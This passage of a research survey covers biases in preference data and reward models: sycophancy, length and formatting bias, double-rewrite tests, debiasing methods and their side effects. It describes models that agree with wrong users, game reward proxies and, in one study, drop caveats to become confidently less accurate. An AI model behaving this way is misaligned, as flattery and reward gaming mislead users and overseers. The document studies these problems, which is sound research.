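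The pressure may instead depend on who rates the replies and how the developers put the question. Arena voters usually judge replies to a claim of their own. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose as if they had written the request. Community Alignment was built to study differences in values, which may have led its annotators to judge more deliberately. Community Alignment's gap is also small among its English examples (+0.7), so language does not explain it.

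This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by showing all three groups the same pairs of answers. The datasets differ in their subjects, their users and the models that wrote the answers, and any of these differences might explain the contrast. Three of the researchers also helped to create Community Alignment, the dataset with the best result. The gap also varies within that dataset. Among annotators in the United States, it was +10.1 for invalid factual claims, though this figure is based on only 375 comparisons.

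Studies of when models become sycophantic give the local reading some indirect support. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, comes before preference training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

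Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that two kinds of sycophancy develop at different stages of training. Models that had only been trained to predict text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. They mostly kept their answer when a user merely objected to it, but every version with further training changed its answer more often, including those given only supervised fine-tuning.

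So a sycophantic model is weak evidence about its raters. A preference stage that adds little sycophancy is also weak evidence about raters in general, because the result applies only to the preference data used for these models. Training on Arena votes might add more. The example answers may also come from older models that developers trained on human approval, in which case raters' tastes would have entered a stage earlier.

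The figures fit better with the view that how much raters reward flattery depends on the setting. HH-RLHF and Community Alignment differ too much for a single human weakness for flattery to explain both. But the Arena is one of the places where raters do reward it, and AI companies care a great deal about winning there.

These results depend on which model does the grading. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other language models grade parts of the same data, and all three graders found a positive gap in every dataset. They agreed much less on individual pairs. When asked which of two answers was more agreeable, or whether they tied, any two graders gave the same verdict only 54 to 61 per cent of the time. The main grader flagged 42 per cent of answers for inappropriate agreement, and one of the others flagged 31 per cent.

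If such errors are random, they make the gaps look smaller than they are, so raters may favour agreement somewhat more than the tables suggest. Errors that the grader shares with the raters are more serious. Suppose a user wrongly insists that Los Angeles lies west of Reno, and the grader makes the same mistake. It will label the claim valid and the answer that confirms it appropriate. A rater who picks that answer then counts as someone who rewards agreement only when the user is right.

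## Tests that edit one feature of an answer

An experimenter can separate length from thoroughness, which votes alone can't do, by lengthening an answer and changing nothing else. If a reward model then scores the longer version higher, length must be responsible, since the question, facts and tone are the same. This is a counterfactual edit, a rewrite that changes one feature of an answer while keeping the rest as constant as possible.

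It is hard to change one feature of an answer without changing others. An experiment needs hundreds or thousands of edits, so researchers have a language model write them, and language models tend to make changes they weren't asked to make. When GPT-4o rewrites a film review to change its sentiment, it nearly always corrects the spelling too. If the reward model penalises misspellings, the score rises for a reason unrelated to sentiment.

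### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by having GPT-4o rewrite every answer twice. To test the effect of positive sentiment, for example, they might have GPT-4o make a negative review positive, then make the positive version negative again. They compare the scores of the two rewrites and leave out the original. GPT-4o has corrected the spelling in both rewrites, so spelling can't explain a difference in their scores. For a positive review, they reverse the order of the steps.

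To see what goes wrong with a single rewrite, the researchers measured the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which no reward model should respond to. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One of these, which began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite began with "Great", had no typos, and scored −5.6. Comparing those two scores wrongly suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, because the rewrite also removed the typos. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again so that it began "It was great", the score stayed at −5.6, so the two rewrites showed no effect from the vowel. Over the whole dataset, the error from single rewrites grew as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

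Suppose an answer's score is F + S, where F is the part due to the feature (F₁ with it, F₀ without it) and S is the part due to everything else the rewriter changes. A single rewrite compares F₁ + S(original) with F₀ + S(rewritten), so the result mixes the effect of the feature with the change in S. A double rewrite compares F₁ + S(rewritten) with F₀ + S(rewritten again), and over many answers the S terms cancel.

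This assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same on average in both directions, and that they add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. Some of Reber and colleagues' published samples cast doubt on the first assumption. When GPT-4o rewrote a list of vegetables to sound negative, it changed "popular choices" to "unpopular choices", and the score fell. The new sentence is more negative, but it also makes a different and probably false factual claim. GPT-4o introduces that kind of falsehood only when making text more negative, so a second rewrite doesn't cancel its effect.

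When Reber and colleagues simply compared the average scores of long and short answers, leading reward models appeared to favour length far more than they did under double rewriting. The researchers suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. They also tested a reward model from the Korean company NCSOFT, designed to correct several biases in an earlier model, including length. They estimated that it had improved less on length than it appeared to, and it may have started penalising complex answers.

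### Five features, judged by models and people

RATE can show what raises a reward model's score, but not whether people share the preference. To test this, Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of answers with RATE's double-rewrite method and had both people and models judge them. They tested length, structure (mainly bulleted or numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing, where a vague answer is plainly worse.

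Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid raters recruited through Prolific judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions called for specialist knowledge. This is a weakness, since they knew what the study was about. Four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data, scored the same pairs. The study also used three general-purpose language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as LLM judges, which are given both answers and asked to pick the better one.

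Bharadwaj and colleagues summarised the choices with two rates. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model, or the human majority, chooses the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. A model can have the same skew as the majority and still have high miscalibration. If each chooses the longer answer in 60 pairs out of 100, these may not be the same 60 pairs, and miscalibration could be as high as 80 per cent.

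| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Pairs with unanimous raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 40 of 95 |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 14 of 89 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 29 of 91 |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | 56 of 98 |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people's | about 50% | 19 of 85 |

(The last column follows from the agreement rates in the study's appendix, which leave out pairs without a clear majority.)

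Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. They disagreed least on structure, at 12.6 per cent, although structure had by far the highest skew. People liked the structured answers just as much, so a high skew is no evidence of a fault until someone has checked it against people. (The published prompt for removing structure is in fact the one for removing flattery. This is presumably a copying slip, because two equally structured answers would hardly have produced such a lopsided result.)

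Miscalibration was much worse for jargon, at above 50 per cent. Two judges choosing independently, one picking the jargon version 47.5 per cent of the time and the other 20.9 per cent, would disagree on about 49 per cent of pairs. People's preferences about jargon were therefore no help in predicting the reward models' preferences.

The researchers also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices on the edited pairs. The average correlation was +0.36 for the reward model and −0.12 for people, so the model tended to prefer answers with more of a feature, while people slightly tended to prefer answers with less.

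These models may have picked up their biases from the raters who supplied their preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time, and when only one was structured, they had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. The lead for jargon is small, and the answers with technical terms may have been better informed, but a reward model trained on these choices can still learn to reward the jargon itself.

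The reward model therefore adds part of what people call rater bias. How much it adds is uncertain, because the Prolific raters were not the people behind the Skywork data and may have preferred plainer writing. Still, 300 human judgements were enough to expose the gap on jargon.

The LLM judges chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, whereas people chose it about 50 per cent of the time and the reward models were close to people. A developer who replaces human raters with an LLM judge could therefore introduce a bias towards flattery that the raters didn't have. The human figure may understate how much flattery sways people when it is aimed at them, because these raters, unlike most Arena voters, were reading replies to somebody else's opinion.

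The sycophancy edits also don't show whether the user's opinion deserved agreement. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by editing the question instead and using problems with known answers. They kept only the problems on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. With the suggestion added, the five reward models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time.

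The older model at 63 per cent may not be the most sycophantic, however. It had got every one of these problems right without a suggestion, but when the user suggested the *right* answer, it chose that answer only 60 per cent of the time. Any suggestion, right or wrong, seems to have made it less accurate. A newer model from the Allen Institute for AI is a clearer case of deference, because it agreed with 99.6 per cent of right suggestions and 58 per cent of wrong ones.

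### Padding and detail

The human result for length is hard to reconcile with the Arena, where longer answers win. Among the edited pairs with a clear majority, people preferred the longer version in only 30 of 89 (33.7 per cent). With only 89 pairs, chance commonly moves the share by about five points, so it can't easily explain a result 16 points below half.

A better explanation is that the two studies measured different things. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer "but change *nothing* else", which mostly means padding it. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a ten-word sentence about exercise grows to 41 words, and "strengthens muscles" becomes "muscular fortification through resistance training". Few people would choose the longer version, though a reader who rejects it may also be objecting to the jargon, so the edit doesn't isolate length perfectly. Arena voters can favour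 long answers for their detail without liking padding.

The raters also differed. Prolific raters earned about $15 an hour and had to justify every choice in writing, which gave them a reason to notice empty paragraphs, whereas Arena voters just click. The edited pairs therefore don't establish how much a hurried voter rewards padding. Showing edited pairs to Arena voters would answer that question.

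The Prolific raters were not a very steady benchmark either. All three agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs, or 16 per cent, whereas three people choosing at random would agree on about a quarter. Individual raters disagreed with the majority in 28 per cent of judgements. A reward model that judged like a typical rater would therefore show a miscalibration of at least about 28 per cent on length, so some of the miscalibration that the study attributes to the models reflects disagreement among the raters.

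Length bias in reward models has also changed since developers began working on it. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer averaging 171 words and a padded correct answer averaging 477. A reward model should choose the correct answer equally often in either form. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to choose the incorrect answer when the correct one was padded than when it was concise.

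The newer models' developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for longer answers, and seem to have overcorrected. But the researchers padded the correct answers without rewriting them back to their original length, so part of the newer models' penalty could be for mistakes or clumsy phrasing that the rewrite introduced.

### Repairing a bias that has a name

Counterfactual edits can also be used to train reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues call their method counterfactual data augmentation. They found pairs in the Skywork data where neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the preferred answer unchanged. They then trained the reward model further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, mixing in some ordinary examples for structure and jargon. This gave the model many pairs in which the feature appeared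 only in the rejected answer.

This reduced average miscalibration from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent and halved the average gap between the models' skew and people's, from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 22.7 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.0. Miscalibration fell by 3.4 points for length and rose by about four for structure and sycophancy, but chance could explain all three changes. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rises to overcorrection, since the models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did.

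One flaw in the design is that each new training pair compares an original winner with a rewritten loser, the one-sided comparison RATE was meant to avoid. A reward model could learn from these pairs to score GPT-4o's rewrites lower in general. That wouldn't explain the improvement on the test pairs, where both answers are rewrites, but it could distort scores elsewhere.

Other repairs change the reward model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) while it scores an answer, without changing its training. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations over padded answers, subtracted the average over concise ones, and removed the component along the resulting direction. This largely closed the gap between padded and concise answers. The same approach failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused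 other losses.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) intervened on individual neurons. They chose five features beforehand: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. Using 500 examples, they found the neurons whose activity rose or fell most closely with each feature, then held those neurons at their median values. This altered 1.7 per cent of the neurons in one reward model and less than 0.1 per cent in another.

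The neuron method produced only tiny gains on direct tests. In the second model, it raised accuracy on pairs where the better answer was shorter from 77.9 to 78.0 per cent, while subtracting points for length raised it to 85.1. The length penalty lowered accuracy where the better answer was longer, and the neuron method avoided that loss. But the neuron method lowered accuracy in both models on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs. Part of the problem may be that Shinoda and colleagues picked the neurons by correlation, so a neuron that tracks length may also track thoroughness.

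The researchers say it is unclear whether their method would work for biases other than the five they studied. Every test in this section has a similar limit, because a feature has to be named before anyone can edit it. Automated searches for unnamed features have to start from the data instead.

Removing a known bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that deducted points for every token. The average answer shortened from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty left both roughly unchanged, so the penalty was responsible. Caveats add tokens, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so training with a length penalty rewards the model for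 dropping caveats.

This repair would have passed a check on length alone. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a repair that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The policy will write different answers once it trains on the repaired reward, and the fixed set doesn't contain them. Skew and miscalibration are both scores of this kind. Ruling out a substitution requires training a policy on the repaired reward, or at least using that reward to select among a policy's answers, and then measuring the other features as well as the one under repair. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported results of this kind to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it.

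## What training does with a small bias in the reward

A reward model's slight bias towards long answers is hard to spot in a few scores, because the shorter of two answers often scores higher. But training reinforces high-scoring answers many thousands of times, so the policy learns to produce whatever features those answers tend to share.

### Choosing the best of 16

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model, and it needs no training. A language model writes N answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Suppose N is 16 and, among answers to the same question, score and length have a correlation of 0.4 (0 means no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one). Suppose also that both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

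A correlation of 0.4 has a modest effect on any one pair. If the model writes two answers, the longer one scores higher about 63 per cent of the time. The best of 16 is a more extreme case, because the largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Each standard deviation of extra score goes with 0.4 standard deviations of extra length, so the chosen answer is longer than average by

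0.4 × 1.77 ≈ 0.7 standard deviations

If answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, the chosen ones average about 235. Few readers would notice 35 extra tokens in one answer. But over a hundred questions, chance typically moves the average by only about five tokens, so a 35-token shift would be unmistakable. Selection makes a bias easier to detect in aggregate, provided somebody measures the right feature.

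The extra length grows more and more slowly as N increases, from about 0.2 standard deviations for the best of 2 to 1.3 for the best of 1,000. Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes the policy, so later answers vary around a new, longer average. Under the same assumptions, training that raises the average score by three of its original standard deviations also raises the average length by 1.2 of its own.

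None of this depends on why long answers score higher, so a policy that grows wordier in training has not necessarily learned an exploit.

### Length in the 2023 experiments

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came with extra length. They trained Llama-7B models in three settings. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack used technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes determined which answer was preferred. RLCD consisted of conversations in which a language model wrote both replies, with prompts that made one of them less helpful.

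| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the score gain left within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

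(The win rates are against the model before reinforcement learning. The judges were language models that imitate human raters.)

In WebGPT, the bias towards longer answers grew at each stage. The longer answer won only 55.7 per cent of the pairs in the preference data. The reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. If scores and lengths are roughly normal, the model scored the longer of two answers higher about 76 per cent of the time. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because the correlation comes from a different set of answers. The policy then more than doubled the length of its answers.

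The length bias grows between the data and the reward model, seemingly because length is easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues tracked reward models' predictions during training and found almost no confidence, on most pairs, about which answer the raters preferred. Where the predictions were confident, they mostly favoured the longer answer, even when raters had preferred the shorter one.

To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared average scores before and after training within each band. A policy that had learned to write better answers of the same length would score higher within the bands. On WebGPT, scores rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands. The 0.02 figure is unreliable, because the trained policy's answers were so much longer that few bands held answers from both models. When the researchers penalised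 the policy more heavily for drifting from the starting model, lengths overlapped more, but gains within bands still made up only 15 per cent of the total.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that gives the highest reward at a target length and less the further an answer is from it. This reproduced nearly all of the gain in win rate. Even so, the WebGPT results suggest that RLHF taught the models more than verbosity. The policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens there, about half as many as the one trained on the reward model. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48 per cent of the time.

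The judges were therefore responding to more than word count, so training on length must have changed something else too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the policy reached the target length by being more descriptive. The result is more damaging to the reward models than to the judges, because on average the reward models did no better than a formula that ignores content.

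Later work found the same pattern with other data and newer models. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary reward model that picked the preferred answer 86.8 per cent of the time when that answer was the longer one and 39.3 per cent when it was the shorter. The double rewrites by Reber and colleagues, however, suggest that plain correlations like Singhal's exaggerate how much reward models respond to length itself, and Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models give padded answers lower scores.

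### When training raises agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when the same process teaches a policy to agree with users who are wrong, and when it teaches the policy to correct them more often. They assume an idealised form of reinforcement learning that finds the best trade-off between high scores and staying close to the starting model. Under this assumption, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

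Take a question in which the user states something false. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user, m₁ the average of e^(βr) over those answers, and m₀ the average over the answers that correct the user. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, so agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀:

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

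When β is small, training raises agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. When β is large, the highest scores dominate the averages, so a few flattering answers with exceptional scores can raise agreement even if a typical correction scores better than a typical flattering answer.

The factor p(1 − p) makes the result depend on the starting model. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.2 above every correction and β is 5, so that m₁/m₀ is e, or about 2.7. Training would raise agreement from 50 to 73 per cent in one model, from 10 to 23 in another, and from 1 to just under 3 in a third. Shapira and colleagues' conclusion that a model confident of the facts is nearly immune holds only for moderate training. With β at 20, the odds of agreement rise about 55-fold, and the model that started at 1 per cent ends above 35.

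Agreement gaps in preference data don't determine which way training shifts the model either. If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly and β is small, the direction depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correction. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine out of ten corrections 60 per cent of the time, but loses to the tenth 99 per cent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so light training would make the model correct users more often.

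Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models score agreeing or correcting replies higher when a user adds pressure to a factual question, either with a wrong suggestion or with a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. With best-of-N sampling from a different model, agreement rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others. An average over all prompts would therefore partly hide the ones on which training encourages flattery.

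Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty, λ, from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim:

λ = (1/β) log(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is not larger than m₀

In the example with β at 5, λ is 0.2, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the policy closest to the result of ordinary training, among all policies that agree no more than the starting model did. They have not yet trained a model with it, and the penalty would not remove the starting model's own sycophancy.

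The larger difficulty is that the penalty applies only where the user is wrong, so developers need to know which of the users' claims are false. They also need software that detects agreement, which an answer can imply through selective framing without stating it. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may exploit the detector's errors.

### Taking length out of the reward

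A program can count tokens, so correcting for length requires no answer key or detector. The most direct correction deducts a fixed amount from the score for every token. When Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty, training failed to raise the reward in two of their three settings. In RLCD, the penalty shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the shorter answers won only 44 per cent of the time against answers from ordinary training.

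*ODIN* instead changes the reward model to produce two numbers for each answer, and only their sum has to match the raters' choices. Additional training terms push one number to follow the token count and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The researchers then discard the length number and train the policy on the other. Eight college students compared the resulting answers with answers of similar length from policies trained with a length penalty, and preferred ODIN's at all three lengths tested.

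The separation was incomplete, though. The remaining number had almost no correlation with length (−0.03), but it was higher for the preferred answer 82.4 per cent of the time when that answer was longer and only 45.4 per cent when it was shorter. ODIN computes its correlation over answers to many different questions, so a preference for the longer of two answers to the same question may persist. The preferred answers may also have been easier to recognise as better when they were longer.

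Both methods treat the relation between length and score as a straight line. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) instead fitted a curve by training a small network to predict the score from length alone. They then trained the reward model to match the raters' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so a constant penalty per token would tend to deduct too little from short answers and too much from long ones.

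They compared the methods by having each reward model choose the better answer in 8,000 pairs. They then trained a policy on those choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate scoring step. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba:

| Reward model | Correct when preferred answer is longer | Correct when it is shorter | Average tokens after DPO | Length-adjusted win rate |
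|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

The fitted curve did best, although the researchers ran the comparison themselves and used GPT-4 as the judge. The results also depend on how developers use the reward. ODIN barely shortened answers here, but when the researchers used the same reward models to pick the best of eight answers, ODIN's picks were the shortest, at 115 tokens against 148 with no correction. Zhao and colleagues also question the goal of removing all correlation with length, because people often have good reason to prefer a more detailed answer, and that preference would be removed too.

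Collecting more preference data of the same kind won't solve the problem. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version of DPO and shows that a model can keep giving weight to an irrelevant feature even with unlimited data. This can happen because preferred answers have more of the feature on average, or because the feature tends to accompany real quality.

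Balancing the data by length may therefore not be enough to remove a length bias. Suppose longer answers tend to have better content, but a developer has removed pairs until preferred and rejected answers are equally long on average. A model that rewards better content will predict that longer answers win more often than they do in the balanced data, and training can correct this by penalising length. This might explain why some newer reward models overcorrect. If raters judged only by quality and the model could measure quality perfectly, training on the unbalanced data would have given length no weight. Real reward models measure quality imperfectly, so they partly use length as a stand-in for it.

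Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data. Ties are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the irrelevant feature, and a coin toss decides which answer is labelled as preferred. A model that relies on the feature will be confidently wrong on about half of the ties, so training reduces its reliance. In the simplest case, if ties make up a quarter of the data and the feature's variance is five times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs, the weight on the feature falls to at most 37.5 per cent of its former value.

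The researchers tested this on a language model that chose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but in the training data irrelevant details such as lobby size were also correlated with quality. When the researchers reversed that correlation, accuracy fell from 92 to 64 per cent with ordinary training, and to 87 per cent with training that included ties.

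Making ties for real conversations is harder, because somebody has to judge that two answers are equally good. A reply under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about this work, concedes that ties can't improve a model beyond the best judgment available. Ties approved by careful raters can reduce a model's reliance on features that fool only hurried raters. If a false answer also fools the careful raters, the ties may teach the model that the false answer is as good as the true one.

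### Displacement to other features

After a developer corrects for length, the policy still gains by raising its score in other ways, but the shift to other features may be small. Suppose the score in the best-of-16 example also has a correlation of 0.2 with a confident tone, and tone is independent of length. The chosen answer is then about 0.35 standard deviations more confident than average. Removing the part of the score that depends on length raises this only to 0.39. The shift is more of a danger when the features are connected, as length and caveats are.

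There is little measured evidence of displacement. The clearest case is a small Llama model that became less accurate and more confident when Lamparth and colleagues penalized it for every token.

Singhal and colleagues report a more ambiguous case. On Stack, they balanced the preference data by length and trained a policy on the resulting reward model. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203, and won 57 per cent of the time against answers from ordinary training. The researchers suggest that the reward model may have relied on "other easy non-length features", but they didn't identify any. The policy may have learned to write better answers or found another way to score well with the simulated judges.

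*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) simulated tie training on a simple model with ten relevant and ten irrelevant features, adding one tie at a time and refitting the model. Some ties increased the model's overall reliance on the irrelevant features, which tie training is meant to reduce. A tie acts on a particular combination of features, and when the model readjusts its other weights, its reliance on other combinations can grow by more than the tie removed.

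Choosing the ties on which the model had the strongest preference worked better than choosing at random. On a version of the hotel task with the irrelevant correlations reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.6 per cent for 500 random ones. These experiments measured reliance on features the researchers had planted, so they don't show how often displacement happens with real preference data.

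The studies of length corrections are only partly reassuring. Policies trained with *ODIN* scored slightly higher than the starting model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and Zhao and colleagues found gains in following instructions. These tests would probably have revealed a shift that badly damaged either ability. But neither study measured whether answers became more confident, more heavily formatted or more flattering as they got shorter, and *ODIN* leaves other kinds of reward hacking to future work. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* argues for treating verbosity, agreeable tone and sycophancy as one problem, which makes sense if a policy can replace one with another.

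## Searches for biases that nobody named in advance

The lists of features that researchers test with regressions and edits are probably incomplete. When Fein and colleagues tested five strong reward models, they found two biases beyond the familiar ones: a preference for the style of particular language models and a sensitivity to answer order. Several groups have therefore built methods that generate such lists automatically.

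### Features learned from pairs of answers

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues start with pairs of answers and at first ignore the votes. They pass each answer through an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists. They then subtract answer B's list from answer A's to get a numerical record of how the two differ. Nobody can read this record directly, because a single change, such as replacing paragraphs with bullet points, alters many of the numbers at once.

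A sparse autoencoder makes it readable. This is a small neural network in two halves. The encoder reduces the difference to 32 numbers, the features, and sets all but about four of them to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original difference from the few that remain:

e_A − e_B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Each d is a pattern of change that is the same for every pair. Each z is the amount of that pattern in one pair, positive if answer A has more of it and negative if B does. Training adjusts the patterns to make the rebuilt differences as close as possible to the real ones. Because each pair can use only about four patterns, the useful patterns to learn are differences that recur across many pairs.

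To name each feature, the researchers showed GPT-5 five answer pairs for which the feature had a large value and asked what distinguished the answers. A second language model then read 300 other pairs and judged which answer in each fitted the description better. The researchers kept a description only if those judgements correlated with the feature's values.

Only the last step uses the votes. For each feature, a logistic regression predicts the vote from that feature and the difference in word count, which gives the feature's effect at equal length.

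Movva and colleagues compared the features with a reward model trained on the same votes to see how much the features capture. They measured this with AUC. Given one random pair that answer A won and another that answer B won, AUC is the chance that a method gives A a higher probability of winning in the first pair than in the second. Guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over seven datasets, the reward model scored 0.766 and the sparse features 0.672. The researchers report that the features achieved 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

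The features also kept 84 per cent of the improvement available from the full embeddings, which implies that the embeddings scored about 0.70. Most of the missing signal was therefore lost before the sparse autoencoder was applied. Sharma's 23 hand-picked features came closer to matching a reward model, though on one dataset and with GPT-4 reading every pair. An automatic list doesn't necessarily predict votes better than a good manual one, but it can include features nobody expected.

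### What the raters turned out to want

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
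| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |

The largest effect in the Arena data is voters' dislike of refusals. In the pairs with the highest values, one answer correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. HH-RLHF's raters, by contrast, preferred the refusal.

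Movva and colleagues then tested how those votes affect a reward model. A model trained on the Arena data picked the right answer on only 8.9 per cent of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would get 25 per cent. After they reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the figure rose to 46.2 per cent, with no loss elsewhere on the benchmark. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the votes and the reward model changed with them. It is less clear whether compliance is an approval exploit, since the voter got what they asked for and the harm may fall on somebody else.

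Community Alignment's annotators marked down answers that digressed into sustainability. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that the topic had nothing to do with the questions. Political preference is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability itself, including in answers to people who want to know about it.

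The +19 for formatting is harder to reconcile with LMSYS's regression, where formatting mattered little once length was in the model. This may be partly because the feature combines headings, lists and bold text, which LMSYS counted separately. LMSYS also adjusted for which model wrote each answer, which Movva and colleagues did not do. If stronger models format more heavily, part of the +19 reflects their strength rather than their formatting. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure that any of these features causes the preference.

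The researchers checked the features against the reasons some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. In 60.4 per cent of 5,000 cases, the reason matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3 per cent for four inactive features chosen at random.

### Guesses from language models

A language model can also read the data and guess at possible biases. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), the model doesn't see which answers won. It writes each guess as a line of code that returns true or false for a given text, for example whether the text exceeds a certain length. A program runs the code on every text, tests whether the pattern is associated with winning or losing, and keeps it only if the association reappears in held-out data.

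Ravuru and Srivastava ran this search on the six parts of RewardBench 2. Length or formatting came up in three of them without any instruction to look for either, although the model that wrote the guesses had probably encountered both in training. In the Focus part, these patterns marked the *rejected* answers, so a reward model could score higher there by penalizing length, whereas training on Arena votes would teach it to favor length.

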